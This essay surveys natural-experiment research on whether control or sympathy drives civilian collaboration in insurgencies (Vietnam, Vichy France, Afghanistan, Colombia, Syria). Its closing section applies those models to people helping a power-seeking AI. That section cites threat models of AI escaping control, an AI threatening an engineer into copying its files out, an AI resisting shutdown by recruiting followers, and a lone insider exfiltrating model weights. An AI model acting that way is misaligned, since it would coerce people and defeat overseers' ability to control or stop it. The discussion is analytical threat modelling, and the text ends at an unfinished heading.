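Kocher and colleagues asked whether bombing populated areas helped the South Vietnamese government. They counted American bombing sorties within two kilometres of more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. They measured control using the part of the Hamlet Evaluation System that rated the Vietcong's military presence from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full insurgent control).

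American aircraft bombed hamlets under full Vietcong control about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control, so a simple correlation between bombing and control would mostly reflect the Air Force's choice of targets. Kocher's team therefore compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Among those under full Vietcong control, 74 percent of the hamlets bombed in September still had that rating in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. Among those under moderate Vietcong control, 39 percent of the bombed hamlets had become contested or moved into government hands, compared with 50 percent of those not bombed.

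The Air Force might still have targeted hamlets where the government was about to lose ground anyway. The researchers therefore used each hamlet's control ratings from July and August as instruments for bombing in September. Hamlets rated closer to Vietcong control in those months received more bombs. The researchers held September's rating constant and assumed that the earlier ratings were then related to control in December only through the bombing. Under that assumption, each extra sortie moved a hamlet between 1.2 and 1.5 points towards the Vietcong by December.

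These estimates are too large to take at face value. When the researchers replaced the number of sorties with a yes-or-no measure of whether aircraft had bombed the hamlet, the estimated effect was 9.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, where the largest possible change is 4 points.

A leak like the bus in the road example could explain this. September's rating contained errors, so the July and August ratings probably still held some information about who really controlled the hamlet. A hamlet rated one point closer to the Vietcong in July received about 0.17 more sorties in September. If it was also 0.2 points closer to the Vietcong in December for reasons unrelated to bombing, the estimated effect of each sortie would be 0.2 ÷ 0.17, or about 1.2 points, even if bombing had no effect.

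Kocher's team tested their instruments and got consistent results from the July and August ratings. But two ratings of the same hamlet a month apart are likely to share a flaw, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the instruments are valid. Dell and Querubin similarly argue that an earlier value of the outcome is unlikely to be a valid instrument because it reflects earlier insurgent activity.

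The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Kocher's team also matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. In that comparison, a hamlet under full Vietcong control was 13 percentage points more likely to remain so if it was bombed, and a contested hamlet was 8 points more likely to fall under moderate Vietcong control. These figures are plausible, although matching cannot remove unrecorded differences, such as ground fighting.

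### Hamlets on either side of a rounding point

Dell and Querubin found a better instrument in the way the Hamlet Evaluation System rounded its scores. For each of its 19 groups of questions, the system rounded a score of 4.4999 down to 4 and a score of 4.5001 up to 5, and that difference could change a hamlet's overall grade. The air planners who chose where to bomb saw the grade but not the unrounded scores, so two hamlets that were almost equally secure could look different to them.

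In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it, compared with an average of 28 percent. From that quarter until the American withdrawal, the difference was 4.4 points, compared with an average of 26 percent. The strikes made security worse, which lowered the next score and led to more bombing.

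The method turns these small differences into estimates of what the average amount of bombing did, compared with none:

| Outcome | Average (%) | Estimated effect of bombing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Vietcong presence in the hamlet | 19 | +15 |
| Active Vietcong guerrilla squad in the village | 38 | +27 |
| Vietcong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16 | +9 |
| Vietcong extorts money or goods from residents | 27 | +23 |
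| Government collects taxes systematically | 70 | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84 | −21 |

The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so their growth suggests that bombing produced new insurgents rather than just drawing existing ones from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that the Vietcong grew weaker in neighbouring areas.

The average hamlet had strikes in 26 percent of months, so the calculation multiplies the raw difference at the threshold by about six. The 27-point rise in guerrilla squads corresponds to a difference of about 4.6 points between hamlets just below and just above the threshold. If the grade had also affected the Vietcong other than through strikes, the calculation would have multiplied that effect by about six too.

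Dell and Querubin therefore looked for other uses of the grade. In the quarter after a hamlet fell just below a threshold, they found no change in American or South Vietnamese ground operations, naval attacks, local defence forces or development teams. Hamlets just above and just below a threshold had also been similar beforehand. During a trial in 1969, the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners, and falling below a threshold that year had no effect on later bombing. Security also differed at the same thresholds as bombing. At the threshold between grades C and D, hamlets on both sides had about a 50 percent chance of being hit in a month, and security hardly differed either.

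The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. Planners would have bombed an important target whatever the grade if they had detailed intelligence about it, so the study provides little evidence about well-informed strikes.

Several of the outcomes are forms of collaboration, such as paying taxes to the government and joining a guerrilla squad, but the rounding thresholds are not a reliable instrument for the effect of control on them. Dell and Querubin estimate that bombing raised armed Vietcong presence by 15 points and the share of households active in the Vietcong's political branch by about 4 points. Dividing 4 by 15 gives 0.27, which would measure the effect of insurgent control on collaboration only if bombing affected collaboration solely through control. People may also have joined the Vietcong out of anger because bombs killed their relatives,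 whether or not insurgents controlled their hamlet, and the ratio would include that effect.

Dell and Querubin made a second comparison, along the boundary between two American military regions. The Marine Corps commanded one region, where it placed small units in villages and supported development projects. The Army commanded the other and relied on heavy firepower and large raids. The Vietcong attacked hamlets just inside the Marine region less often and were less likely to be present in them. People there also had better opinions of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government.

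Conditions before the Americans arrived were fairly similar on both sides of the boundary, as were the soldiers' scores on the armed forces' entrance test. Dell and Querubin cannot rule out other differences between the two services, or tell which part of the Marines' approach mattered. The boundary is also a poor instrument for control, because the services differed in how they treated civilians as well as in how much security they provided.

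Both Vietnam studies estimate the effects of military methods, not the effect of control on collaboration. Still, together they provide good evidence that an army can lose control of people by bombing them.

### The demarcation line in occupied France

After France's defeat in 1940, the armistice divided most of the country into a zone occupied directly by German forces and one administered by the French government at Vichy. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, treated the exact position of the demarcation line as locally arbitrary. If they were right, communes (French municipalities) just on either side of the line should have been otherwise much alike, and comparing them would show how the type of ruler affected resistance.

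Ferwerda and Miller studied communes in four departments near the demarcation line between German-occupied and Vichy France, and found more resistance on the German side. They concluded that an occupier faces less resistance when it hands authority to local people. They argued that French groups with a share of power under Vichy were less likely to resist, and violent resistance was greater in areas dominated by groups the regime had excluded.

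In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro (2016) replied that the line followed strategic railways. Three days before the armistice talks began, Hitler discussed the terms with his generals. General Alfred Jodl drew the planned line on a map, taking care to keep two railways in German hands. One crossed central France from Belfort to Nantes, and the other ran from Tours through Bordeaux to the Spanish border. French resisters later attacked these railways because the Germans used them to move troops and supplies.

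At least 66 percent of the sabotage in the four departments was against railways. Only 17 percent of the communes had a double-track line, the kind that carried most long-distance traffic, but 78 percent of the sabotage took place in them. Kocher and Monteiro repeated their comparison with Ferwerda and Miller's own sabotage data. Their averages imply the following picture for communes within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line:

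| | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of communes | 159 | 149 |
| Communes with a double-track railway | 53 | 18 |
| Sabotage attacks per commune with such a railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Sabotage attacks per commune without one | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Sabotage attacks per commune overall | 1.02 | 0.40 |

The average commune in the German zone had more than twice as much sabotage as the average commune in the Vichy zone, but the location of the railways accounts for nearly all of the gap. The difference between zones was small among railway communes and among communes without railways. With the same proportion of railway communes as the Vichy zone, the German zone would have averaged about 0.45, close to Vichy's 0.40.

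Ferwerda and Miller published a detailed reply in July 2015, which Kocher and Monteiro summarise and answer in an appendix. Ferwerda and Miller argued that railways were not the only influence on the line, since German commanders adjusted it on the ground and French and German negotiators altered it later. In two of the four departments, the main railway was about 20 kilometres from the line, too far to explain differences between communes very close to the line.

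Kocher and Monteiro accept that other factors affected the line, but point out that small adjustments did not move the strategic railways into the other zone. In the other two departments, Cher and Saône-et-Loire, the railway ran close to the line, and these departments accounted for more than three quarters of the sabotage. New data in Ferwerda and Miller's reply also showed 2.5 to 4 times as much multiple-track railway on the German side. This imbalance would distort the comparison even if it were an accident.

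Ferwerda and Miller also reported in their reply that railway sabotage remained higher in the German zone after adjusting for total track length, with each kilometre of double track counted as two. Kocher and Monteiro objected that a minor branch line was worth far less than half as much as a trunk line to anyone trying to stop German trains. In the same reply, Ferwerda and Miller found no significant difference between the two zones in sabotage per kilometre of multiple-track railway.

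The two sides also disagreed about who carried out the attacks. Of 686 sabotage attacks with complete dates, only 32 happened before the Germans dismantled the line in early 1943. After that, a group from the former Vichy zone could walk a few kilometres and blow up a railway in the German zone. Ferwerda and Miller answered that most resisters operated locally and that the old border still mattered in 1944. They also noted that a list of Allied railway targets included very few places in their sample. Kocher and Monteiro replied that the list came from a smaller plan against railway equipment and omitted the targets of the main plan against railway lines.

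Kocher and Monteiro are more convincing about the line itself, since Ferwerda and Miller's own data show the imbalance in railways. But they have not shown that the type of ruler made no difference. Only 18 communes in the Vichy zone within 10 kilometres of the line had a double-track railway, so the difference of 0.2 attacks between the zones has a margin of error of about 2.3. They also acknowledge that adjusting for railways does not account for everything else located near them. The main road from Paris to Bordeaux followed the same route as the railway, and France's most important munitions factories were at Le Creusot, near another strategic railway.

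The dates of the attacks weaken the evidence on control and collaboration as much as the railways do. An attack is a form of defection if the attacker lives under the group being attacked, but the records list where a bomb went off, not where the bomber lived. Even if the line had been drawn completely at random, the comparison would have been between two kinds of ruler, not between stronger and weaker control.

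*Lines of Demarcation* concludes more broadly that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research behind it, because researchers need history to establish how each place ended up on its side of the line. Later work from the same project explains the location of resistance differently. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* reports a preliminary finding that both German repression and French resistance depended on how common political extremists of the left and right were in each locality. If this holds up, political commitment influenced where people resisted, which gives some support to the view that sympathy matters.

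### Studies that come close

*The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) uses a wartime boundary to study effects that appeared after the fighting. It compares parts of northern Italy that Germany took over directly during the Second World War with neighbouring areas under Italian Fascist rule, which had long been similar. People under direct German rule suffered harsher persecution, and radical opposition had more support in their areas after the war.

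*Rebel Rule Leaves Lasting Damage to Citizen-State Ties in Côte d'Ivoire* compared communities on either side of a ceasefire boundary. The Forces Nouvelles rebels had governed one side. Roughly seven years after the country reunited, the researchers surveyed people's attitudes and concluded from the comparison that rebel rule had damaged people's relationship with the state.

This study is closer to the question because the boundary separated areas the rebels controlled from areas they did not. But people's attitudes seven years later do not show whom they helped during the war. Someone might have fed and paid the rebels while they were in charge, resented it, and blamed the state for leaving the area to them.

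No study published by late 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of control on wartime collaboration. In October 2025, Kikuta and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study using a boundary, a threshold or a similar design to identify the effect of territorial control, and the only instrument they discussed was Liu's. So Kalyvas's claim that control produces collaboration still depends on historical cases, correlations and theory.

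### A design that would isolate control

Planners in Vietnam used the rounded grades to decide where to bomb. If they had used them to decide where to station soldiers, hamlets just below a threshold would have received more government control than nearly identical hamlets just above it, creating the right conditions for a natural experiment. Dell and Querubin found only one other programme that relied directly on individual hamlets' grades, the Accelerated Pacification Campaign of 1968, which aimed to drive the Vietcong out of hamlets graded D or E.

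That campaign did try to change control, but it came before the computerised system, when advisers still chose the grades themselves. An adviser who wanted troops for a hamlet could have marked it down from C to D, so hamlets on either side of the cut-off may have differed in ways that also affected collaboration.

A better opportunity would arise if an army had to close half of its 200 village posts to guard a pipeline elsewhere, and chose which ones by lottery. The villages that lost their posts would then be similar, on average, to those that kept them. The army would also stay the same size, which would reduce the problem Kikuta's team describe, provided villagers did not take the closures as a sign that the government was losing the war.

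The closures would have to change as little as possible apart from the army's control. If a post had a clinic or employed local cooks, the government would need to keep the clinic open and keep paying the cooks. It would also have to use artillery and aircraft in the same way in both groups of villages. People in every village would need the same telephone number for giving information, since otherwise closing a post would remove the easiest way to inform as well as the army's control.

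Researchers would need to interview the same people before and after the closures, including anyone who moved away. They would measure control by where soldiers slept and patrolled, and sympathy with an indirect method such as a list experiment. Insurgents would probably visit the villages soldiers had left more often, so researchers would have to compare the share of witnesses who informed instead of the number of tips.

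Suppose the closures reduced government control by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 25 percent of witnesses informed in the abandoned villages, compared with 40 percent in the others. The estimated effect of control would be 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3. If informing rates typically varied between villages by about 20 percentage points, a study with 100 villages in each group would have a margin of error of about 0.11, so the estimated effect would be clearly greater than zero. With only 15 villages in each group, the margin would be about 0.29, and the same estimate would be barely distinguishable from no effect.

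This would establish only one of the two directions. To find out whether collaboration produces control, researchers would need something that changed people's willingness to help without directly changing where soldiers were deployed. For example, a government might introduce an anonymous tip line in randomly chosen districts while keeping the number of troops in every district the same. If the line brought in more tips and the army then gained ground in those districts, the tips would be the likely reason. The extra tips would also have to be about insurgents in the districts with the line, because tips about insurgents in neighboring districts could raise the army's control in districts without it too.

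Researchers could not ethically ask an army to abandon villages by lottery, because villagers who had helped the army might be killed. They would have to wait for an army to do something similar for its own reasons, and they would need to have surveyed the villages before anyone knew which army posts would close.

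## Evidence that conduct and services change support

Suppose an army keeps 30 soldiers in each of two similar villages. In one village the soldiers pay for their food and deal fairly with complaints, and in the other they steal chickens and beat people at checkpoints. If only control produced collaboration, both villages would give the army equally good information. If the first village gave better information, control could not be the whole explanation.

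Real cases are harder to interpret because conduct and control tend to change together. A group that is gaining ground has the means to run clinics, while one that is losing may start to loot. Kalyvas counts benefits among the ways control produces collaboration, so a popular clinic in a well-garrisoned town is not evidence against his theory. Researchers need to compare groups that behave differently but have the same amount of control, or show that control did not change when conduct did.

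If better conduct brought in more information and the army then gained ground without reinforcements, this could also help show that support produces control. An anonymous tip line could help in the same way.

### Courts without secure territory

The Taliban offered justice in many places they did not firmly hold. *Courting Civilians During Conflict* (Grasse, Sexton and Wright 2024) studies their mobile courts in Afghanistan. The Taliban left contact details in villages, and a judge would drive in when someone called. Most cases were about land, property or divorce. The judges came from elsewhere and rotated between districts, which made them harder to bribe. Government courts were slow, expensive and often corrupt. The paper quotes the researcher Ashley Jackson, who argues that the Taliban began governing places before they captured them.

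Field researchers asked Taliban officials and local elders where the courts operated in 2011, 2012 and 2013. Grasse and colleagues combined these reports with quarterly surveys that NATO had commissioned since late 2008, and with records of attacks. They could not simply compare districts with and without courts, because the Taliban probably sent judges to places where their support was already growing.

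They used trajectory balancing, which weights the comparison districts so that their average support for the Taliban follows the same path as support in the court districts before the courts arrived. Suppose support in the three years before was 20, 22 and 24 percent in the court districts, 18, 20 and 22 percent in one district without a court, and 22, 24 and 26 percent in another. If the two comparison districts are weighted equally, their average matches the court districts in each year. If that average then rises to 26 percent while support in the court districts rises to 31 percent, the estimated effect of the courts is 5 percentage points.

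The actual estimates were:

| Outcome | Typical level (%) | Change after courts arrived (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a dispute to a state court | 46 | −7 |
| Thinks the Taliban's return to power would be good | 21 | +5 |
| Says the government has more influence locally than its opponents | 71 | −7 |
| District had a violent property dispute that year | 15 | −6 |
| District had a recorded case of insurgents intimidating civilians that year | 25 | +15 |

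In relative terms, willingness to use state courts fell by 15 percent and support for the Taliban's return rose by 23 percent. Court districts also had about 11 more insurgent attacks a year than expected, excluding roadside bombs, an increase equal to 69 percent of the average in the comparison districts. They had about eight more roadside bomb incidents as well.

Grasse and colleagues adjusted for control only before the courts arrived, using three signs of it: which side people said had more influence, whether survey teams could enter the district, and whether it had a coalition base. The results were consistent. But the government's perceived influence fell after the courts arrived. Good court rulings may have weakened the government's position, or fighters may have arrived with the judges and changed both public opinion and the balance of power. Adjusting for influence after the courts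 arrived would not settle this, because any loss of government influence that the courts caused would be part of their effect.

Because intimidation rose, people may also have praised the Taliban out of fear. Grasse and colleagues found that people did not become more likely to refuse to answer questions, and that the results were the same among respondents who said they felt very comfortable during the interview. This is only partly reassuring, because frightened people can claim to be comfortable. False answers are a less likely explanation for the fall in violent property disputes, which was measured using incident reports. Reports of ordinary crime did not fall, so the decline was probably not due to villagers reporting less to outsiders.

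The courts may have worked partly by making the Taliban's threats more precise. Someone who is as likely to be punished for staying loyal as for informing has little reason to stay loyal. If accused people can prove their innocence in court, loyalty offers some protection. A group that holds fair trials could therefore deter more informers than an equally strong group that shoots suspects on the spot.

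People could also want the Taliban to stay without liking them. A family that won a land case in a Taliban court might lose the land if the government returned and reversed the ruling. In Ghaziabad district, two families had fought over a forest, and the loser of an earlier arbitration had ignored the decision. Taliban judges settled the case and threatened arson against whichever family broke the ruling. Even villagers with little sympathy for the Taliban approved, because the feud had made the whole village unsafe. Their support depended on the judgment and on the Taliban's power to enforce it.

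The study bears on both causal directions. A limited form of Taliban rule, a visiting judge, seems to have changed opinion, which may then have helped the Taliban fight. Grasse and colleagues suggest that people who turned away from the state stopped warning it about attacks. Among 62,199 people surveyed, those who would use a government court were 14 percentage points more likely to say they would report a roadside bomb than others in the same district and survey round.

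This second step is much weaker than the first. The surveys began asking about bombs only after the courts were operating, so nobody can tell whether the courts changed the answers. The attack and opinion data are yearly, which is too coarse to show whether opinion changed first. If more fighters came with the judges, attacks could have risen without more help from civilians. Grasse and colleagues found no consistent change in recruitment, but armies rarely observe recruitment.

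A few courts later closed, mostly because the Taliban's Quetta and Peshawar branches disagreed over turf. Grasse and colleagues believe that local opinion and fighting had little to do with these closures. If so, and if the fighters stayed when the judges left, the closures would make a good natural experiment. The main analysis did not use them this way, and there may be too few for a precise estimate.

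### Testing conduct apart from control

A survey experiment can vary a group's conduct without exposing anyone to it. In *Out-Competing Rivals*, De Bruin, Levy and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 2,400 people in 54 Colombian municipalities where several armed groups were competing. In their conjoint experiment, respondents judged hypothetical options whose features the researchers varied at random.

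Suppose each respondent reads about two invented groups. One consults local leaders, provides no services and rarely uses violence, while the other ignores local leaders, repairs roads and often beats people. The survey combines these features at random for each respondent, so groups that consult leaders are no more likely on average to repair roads or avoid violence than groups that do not. If respondents choose groups that consult leaders 56 percent of the time and the others 44 percent, consulting leaders adds 12 points to a group's chance of being chosen.

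De Bruin and colleagues found that people judged armed groups less negatively if the groups respected community norms, involved local leaders in decisions, provided services, or limited violence. Differences in who controlled each respondent's home can't easily explain these results, because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions of the groups and all the municipalities were contested.

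Even when a conjoint experiment randomly assigns the features it describes, respondents can still make assumptions about features it leaves out. They may prefer a group that runs a clinic because they assume it is also strong enough to protect its supporters. To hold control constant in respondents' minds, the experiment has to state how strong each group is. Researchers could then ask people to choose between a considerate group that is losing the war and a brutal one that is winning. If most people who disliked the brutal group still said they would cooperate with it, the experiment would show that sympathy and expected collaboration can differ.

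Choices between hypothetical groups show what people value when they have nothing at stake, not what they would do if armed men asked them for food. "Less negatively" is also a relative judgement, since someone might prefer an armed group that consults the village council to one that doesn't and still want both to leave.

*Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War* (Blair, Moscoso-Rojas and colleagues, 2022) tested a change in real services across 149 rural communities in parts of Colombia that the FARC had once dominated. Although 81 percent of residents said an armed group had controlled their community in the past, no group controlled any of these communities at the time of the study. The researchers randomly chose 72 of the communities for ComunPaz, a programme that ran between October 2018 and May 2019.

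ComunPaz brought together the police, municipal inspectors who handle petty cases, and elected village councils. Over three months, each community received four days of workshops on which authority was responsible for which kinds of dispute and how the authorities could work together. Participants then drew up a guide to resolving disputes and displayed it in the village. About seven months after the programme ended, interviewers questioned 2,673 residents and 1,182 local leaders.

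Leaders in the ComunPaz communities were 9 percentage points less likely to report an unresolved dispute than leaders elsewhere, 58 percent of whom reported one. Residents' trust in the municipal inspectors rose by about 6 points. Trust in armed groups fell by 1.5 points, but only 3.3 percent of residents in the other communities trusted them, so it had little room to fall.

The indirect questions provide weaker evidence. A list experiment found no effect of ComunPaz on whether people took disputes to armed groups, but it was too imprecise to rule one out. In an endorsement experiment, a police endorsement raised support for a policy by 0.2 standard deviations more in ComunPaz communities than elsewhere. About two thirds of that difference arose because support for unendorsed policies was lower in ComunPaz communities, and support for police-endorsed policies was only slightly higher there.

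ComunPaz comes closest of these studies to holding control constant. Communities were chosen at random to take part, so earlier differences in control should have balanced out on average, and four days of workshops could not have given the state much more control. But the programme brought police into villages they rarely visited, so their presence may explain part of its effect. Armed groups were also active at some point in 23 of the 72 ComunPaz communities.

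The results suggest that better justice can slightly improve people's opinion of the state without a change in who rules. But residents did not become more likely to take their disputes to the police, the inspectors or the village councils. When interviewers gave residents a petition asking municipal authorities to do more to resolve disputes, ComunPaz communities were 18 percentage points less likely to return any signed copies. Blair and colleagues suggest that the programme had already met some of the demand. For safety, the researchers excluded places where an armed group could punish people for dealing with the police, so the experiment cannot show whether conduct matters there.

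### Harm to civilians and tips to the army

Tips measure what people did rather than what they thought. Wright and colleagues used military records of 97,006 pieces of intelligence that Afghan and coalition forces collected, mostly from civilians in person. For each district and week from 2006 to 2014, they compared the number of tips with the number of insurgent attacks that had killed or injured civilians the week before. The insurgents were attacking soldiers and also hit bystanders, so they had not chosen the victims as suspected informers.

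Tips increased after such attacks. When harmful incidents rose by one standard deviation, or about one extra incident every three weeks in an average district, people gave 12 percent more tips than the weekly average. Every five or six incidents led to about one extra tip the following week. The absolute effect was small because an average district produced only one tip every two weeks.

Wright and colleagues compared each district with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in terrain, loyalty and control. They also adjusted for nationwide changes each week and for the previous four weeks of fighting in the district. The direction of the result stayed the same when they allowed each district's average to differ from year to year. They did not measure control directly, but large changes in control seldom happen from one week to the next, and moving even a company of about 140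 soldiers for more than a few days took substantial preparation.

Soldiers already nearby could still have patrolled more after an attack, giving villagers more chances to talk to them. But if patrols explained the result, tips should also have risen after mortar and rocket attacks. Wright and colleagues found no clear increase after those weapons caused civilian casualties. Attackers fire these weapons from a distance, so witnesses often can't tell who is responsible. This suggests that whom people blamed mattered more than how many soldiers came by.

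Conduct can change whether civilians collaborate without changing their sympathy for the side they help. Someone whose cousin has died in a Taliban bombing may inform on the bombers out of revenge, without liking the soldiers who receive the tip. This could explain why tips increased even though Lyall and colleagues found that harm by the Taliban did not raise support for foreign forces. The two studies also covered different people, since Lyall's team interviewed men in Pashtun areas and the military records covered the whole country.

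The tips were useful to the army. When tips about roadside bombs rose by one standard deviation, forces found 11 percent more bombs the following week. More tips also preceded more arrests, raids and discoveries of weapons. Berman and colleagues' evidence on Iraq lacked this link between information and military success. However, clearing bombs is not the same as controlling a district, and Wright and colleagues did not test whether the government held more territory afterwards.

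The army would not release comparable records of harm by its own side, so Wright and colleagues turned to surveys. Condra and Wright had used Afghan surveys in a 2019 article to study how people's willingness to report a bomb varied with how careful they thought each side was to avoid civilian casualties. Wright and colleagues examined answers on the same subject from 86,524 people in 2013 and 2014. Of these, 45 percent said they were very likely to report a bomb. Those who thought the government did too little to avoid casualties were about 9 percentage points less likely to say so, and those who thought the insurgents did too little were 11 points more likely.

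These estimates compare people in the same district and adjust for whether police patrolled at least weekly, whether the village seemed insecure and whether people thought the Taliban were gaining strength. They do more than most studies to separate conduct from control, although residents' impressions are a rough measure of control. If control alone determined who informed, opinions about each side's care for civilians should have made little difference after these adjustments.

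The main doubt is that people's sympathies may shape both how they judge the army and whether they say they would collaborate. A government supporter may excuse the army's mistakes and also promise to report bombs, while an opponent does neither. People would then see the army as careful because they already sympathised with the government, and changing the army's behaviour might have little effect on collaboration. Adjusting for whether people thought the government was going in the wrong direction reduces this problem, but two people who share that complaint may still favour different sides.

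In a 2010 working paper, Condra and coauthors studied the effects of actual harm by government and coalition forces in Afghanistan. They matched districts on past trends in violence, but not on who controlled them. A typical incident in which these forces killed or injured civilians led to about one more violent incident in an average district over the next six weeks, and violence remained higher for up to six months. They suspected that the harm was helping insurgents recruit, because a sudden loss of tips should have had a faster effect. They found no similar reaction in Iraq, so the size of the response probably depends on the war.

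Victims may judge an attack by its circumstances as well as its result. *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality* (2019) draws on 87 interviews with Afghans whom coalition attacks had harmed, and argues that they cared whether the harm seemed unintended and necessary. The interviews concern attitudes and did not measure control. They therefore help explain why people might react to an army's conduct, but do not show how much more help an army would gain by behaving better.

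### Aid and secure control

Several studies find that aid wins civilian support only where control is already secure. The clearest example is *Winning Hearts and Minds for Rebel Rulers* (2021), which studied aid that passed through opposition councils in rebel areas of Syria. Aid improved people's opinion of the councils where military control was uncontested, but not in communities where rebel groups were fighting each other.

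Interviews in Aleppo and Saraqeb suggested some reasons. A council that cannot protect people loses credibility whatever services it delivers. Fighting also makes services harder to provide, and where several organisations hand out aid, people may not know which one to credit.

The same project could attract people in one place and frighten them in another. Suppose that welcoming a government clinic is worth 2 to a villager if the government stays, but −3 if insurgents take over and punish those who welcomed it. In a secure district where the government has a 90 percent chance of staying, the expected value is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. In a contested district where the chance is 40 percent, it is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1, so a villager there is safer keeping away, even if they need the clinic just as much.

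Sexton (2016), in *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency*, studied Afghanistan using random variation in how the United States administered some of its counterinsurgency aid. Aid similarly reduced insurgent violence only in districts that pro-government forces already controlled. In contested districts it significantly increased violence, because insurgents attacked to stop projects that might weaken them.

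That increase in violence could have occurred because the aid was making the government more popular, since insurgents would have had little reason to attack a project that nobody cared about. It therefore does not show that the aid failed to win people over. The Syrian study is better evidence about support because it measured opinion, although it examined fighting among rebels rather than between rebels and the government.

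Neither study assigned control at random. Sexton's method can isolate the effect of aid within contested districts and within controlled ones, but the controlled districts may also have had easier terrain, better officials or residents who already liked the government, any of which could have made aid more effective. Similarly, rebel groups in Syria may have fought over towns that were already unusually divided. Both studies fit the view that a group needs control before its services can win support, but they do not prove that control made services more effective.

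The effect of aid also seems to depend on where the insurgents come from. According to the American Economic Association's summary of research by Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov, development aid in Afghanistan helped suppress the insurgency in some regions, but may have been counterproductive where insurgents came from outside the local communities. One possible reason is that local insurgents rely on their neighbours to feed them and not inform on them, so they lose more if aid changes their neighbours' minds. Insurgents supplied from elsewhere lose less by attacking a popular project, much as Zhukov's models predict for groups with outside resources.

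People also care what a project does. Using Afghan data, Child (2022) found in *Losing Hearts & Minds* that uncontroversial projects improved people's opinions of development and contentious ones made them worse. People with more favourable opinions of development also supported the government more and the rebels less. That last result is only a correlation, and people who already liked the government might have thought better of anything it built.

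A related study of Syria, the Feinstein International Center's *Impact of foreign aid on rebel governance in Syria*, suggests that secure control is not always enough to win support. It covers 27 rebel-held communities between 2014 and 2016. Aid raised people's opinion of governing institutions rooted in the community's own networks and aspirations, but lowered their opinion of institutions they did not accept as their rightful rulers. Since rebels held every community, the difference between government and rebel control cannot explain these opposite reactions, although the rebels' hold may have been firmer in some places than in others. Residents' earlier view of their rulers apparently affected whether they saw the aid as a service or as a reason for resentment.

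## What each causal direction predicts about people facing a dominant AI

No AI system has ever ruled a population, so nobody can observe how people would treat one that was gaining power. But researchers have begun to ask who might help an AI that pursued its own goals and gained power over people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Someone might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, or because they think humans should have less control over AI. People with strong emotional attachments to AI systems might also try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. According to the report, it is very uncertain how common these motives are.

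In civil war terms, the AI would be the insurgent and human governments the incumbent. Collaboration could mean giving the AI money, passwords or computing power, doing physical tasks for it, or obstructing attempts to shut it down. Sympathy would mean privately wanting it to win. An engineer who copies an AI's files to an outside server because it has threatened to expose a secret is collaborating without sympathy.

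In some published scenarios, people sympathize with AI systems before those systems gain control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which people befriend robots, campaign for their rights and eventually let AI systems hold office. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that AI systems might win public support by taking on human traits and encouraging emotional attachment.

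*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay, describes an AI that gains support through both sympathy and expectations of victory. The AI runs in one large data centre and cannot seize infrastructure without risking shutdown, so it builds a following. The first followers are fervent believers. Others join because they think the partnership is good for the economy, and the most sophisticated are told more bluntly, "You can't win—so help us and join the ride". The essay suggests that 25 to 30 percent of the public would readily adopt a fanatical new belief system, but it offers no data for that figure and describes the whole scenario as very uncertain.

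### The rival predictions

The predictions that follow are inferences from theories of civil war, not claims that these works make. Suppose a person helps the AI if:

pB + s > (1 − p)L

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI will win. B is how much better helpers would fare than other people if it won, L is the punishment for having helped if it lost, and s is the person's sympathy for the AI. The person therefore helps when p exceeds (L − s)/(B + L).

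If B is 1 and L is 3, someone with no sympathy helps only when they think the AI has more than a 75 percent chance of winning. Someone with an s of 2 helps above 25 percent, and someone with an s of 3 helps if they think it has any chance.

Suppose 1,000 people have jobs that would let them help. If only the AI's prospects matter, all 1,000 have an s of zero. If only sympathy matters, 50 help whatever the odds and the rest never do. If both matter, 10 have an s of 3, 40 have an s of 2, and the other 950 have an s of zero.

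| Chance that the AI wins, as people see it | Helpers if only its prospects matter | Helpers if only sympathy matters | Helpers if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Back to 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If control drives collaboration, an AI should have few helpers until it looks likely to win. Their number should then rise quickly, mostly among people who never liked it, and fall again if it loses ground. The real change would be less abrupt than in the table, because people differ in what they know and how much they fear punishment. An AI that already ruled a city could punish residents directly, so they might obey it even if they expected it to lose elsewhere.

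If sympathy drives control, people should start helping the AI while it is still weak. They should come mainly from those already attached to AI systems or committed to the idea of AI rule, and their help should be part of the reason it gains power. Few of them should stop helping after a setback.

If both matter, a small sympathetic minority could decide the outcome at the start. Suppose 1,000 people give the AI a 10 percent chance of winning, and the 10 most committed each raise that by 2 points, to 30 percent. That persuades another 40 to join. If each of them adds 1.25 points, the chance reaches 80 percent and the other 950 join too. Without the first 10, nobody would have helped. But the later helpers join only if they notice that the AI's chances have improved. If the first helpers act in secret, the AI grows stronger while most people's expectations stay the same.

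Early helpers could matter even more to an AI than they do in a civil war. Guerrillas need food and silence from civilians every day, so they suffer when supporters drift away. An AI might need only one employee to copy its files to a server that its developer cannot reach. That could take an hour, and the employee's later regret would not undo it. Losing support after a setback would then hurt the AI less than it would a guerrilla army.

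### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

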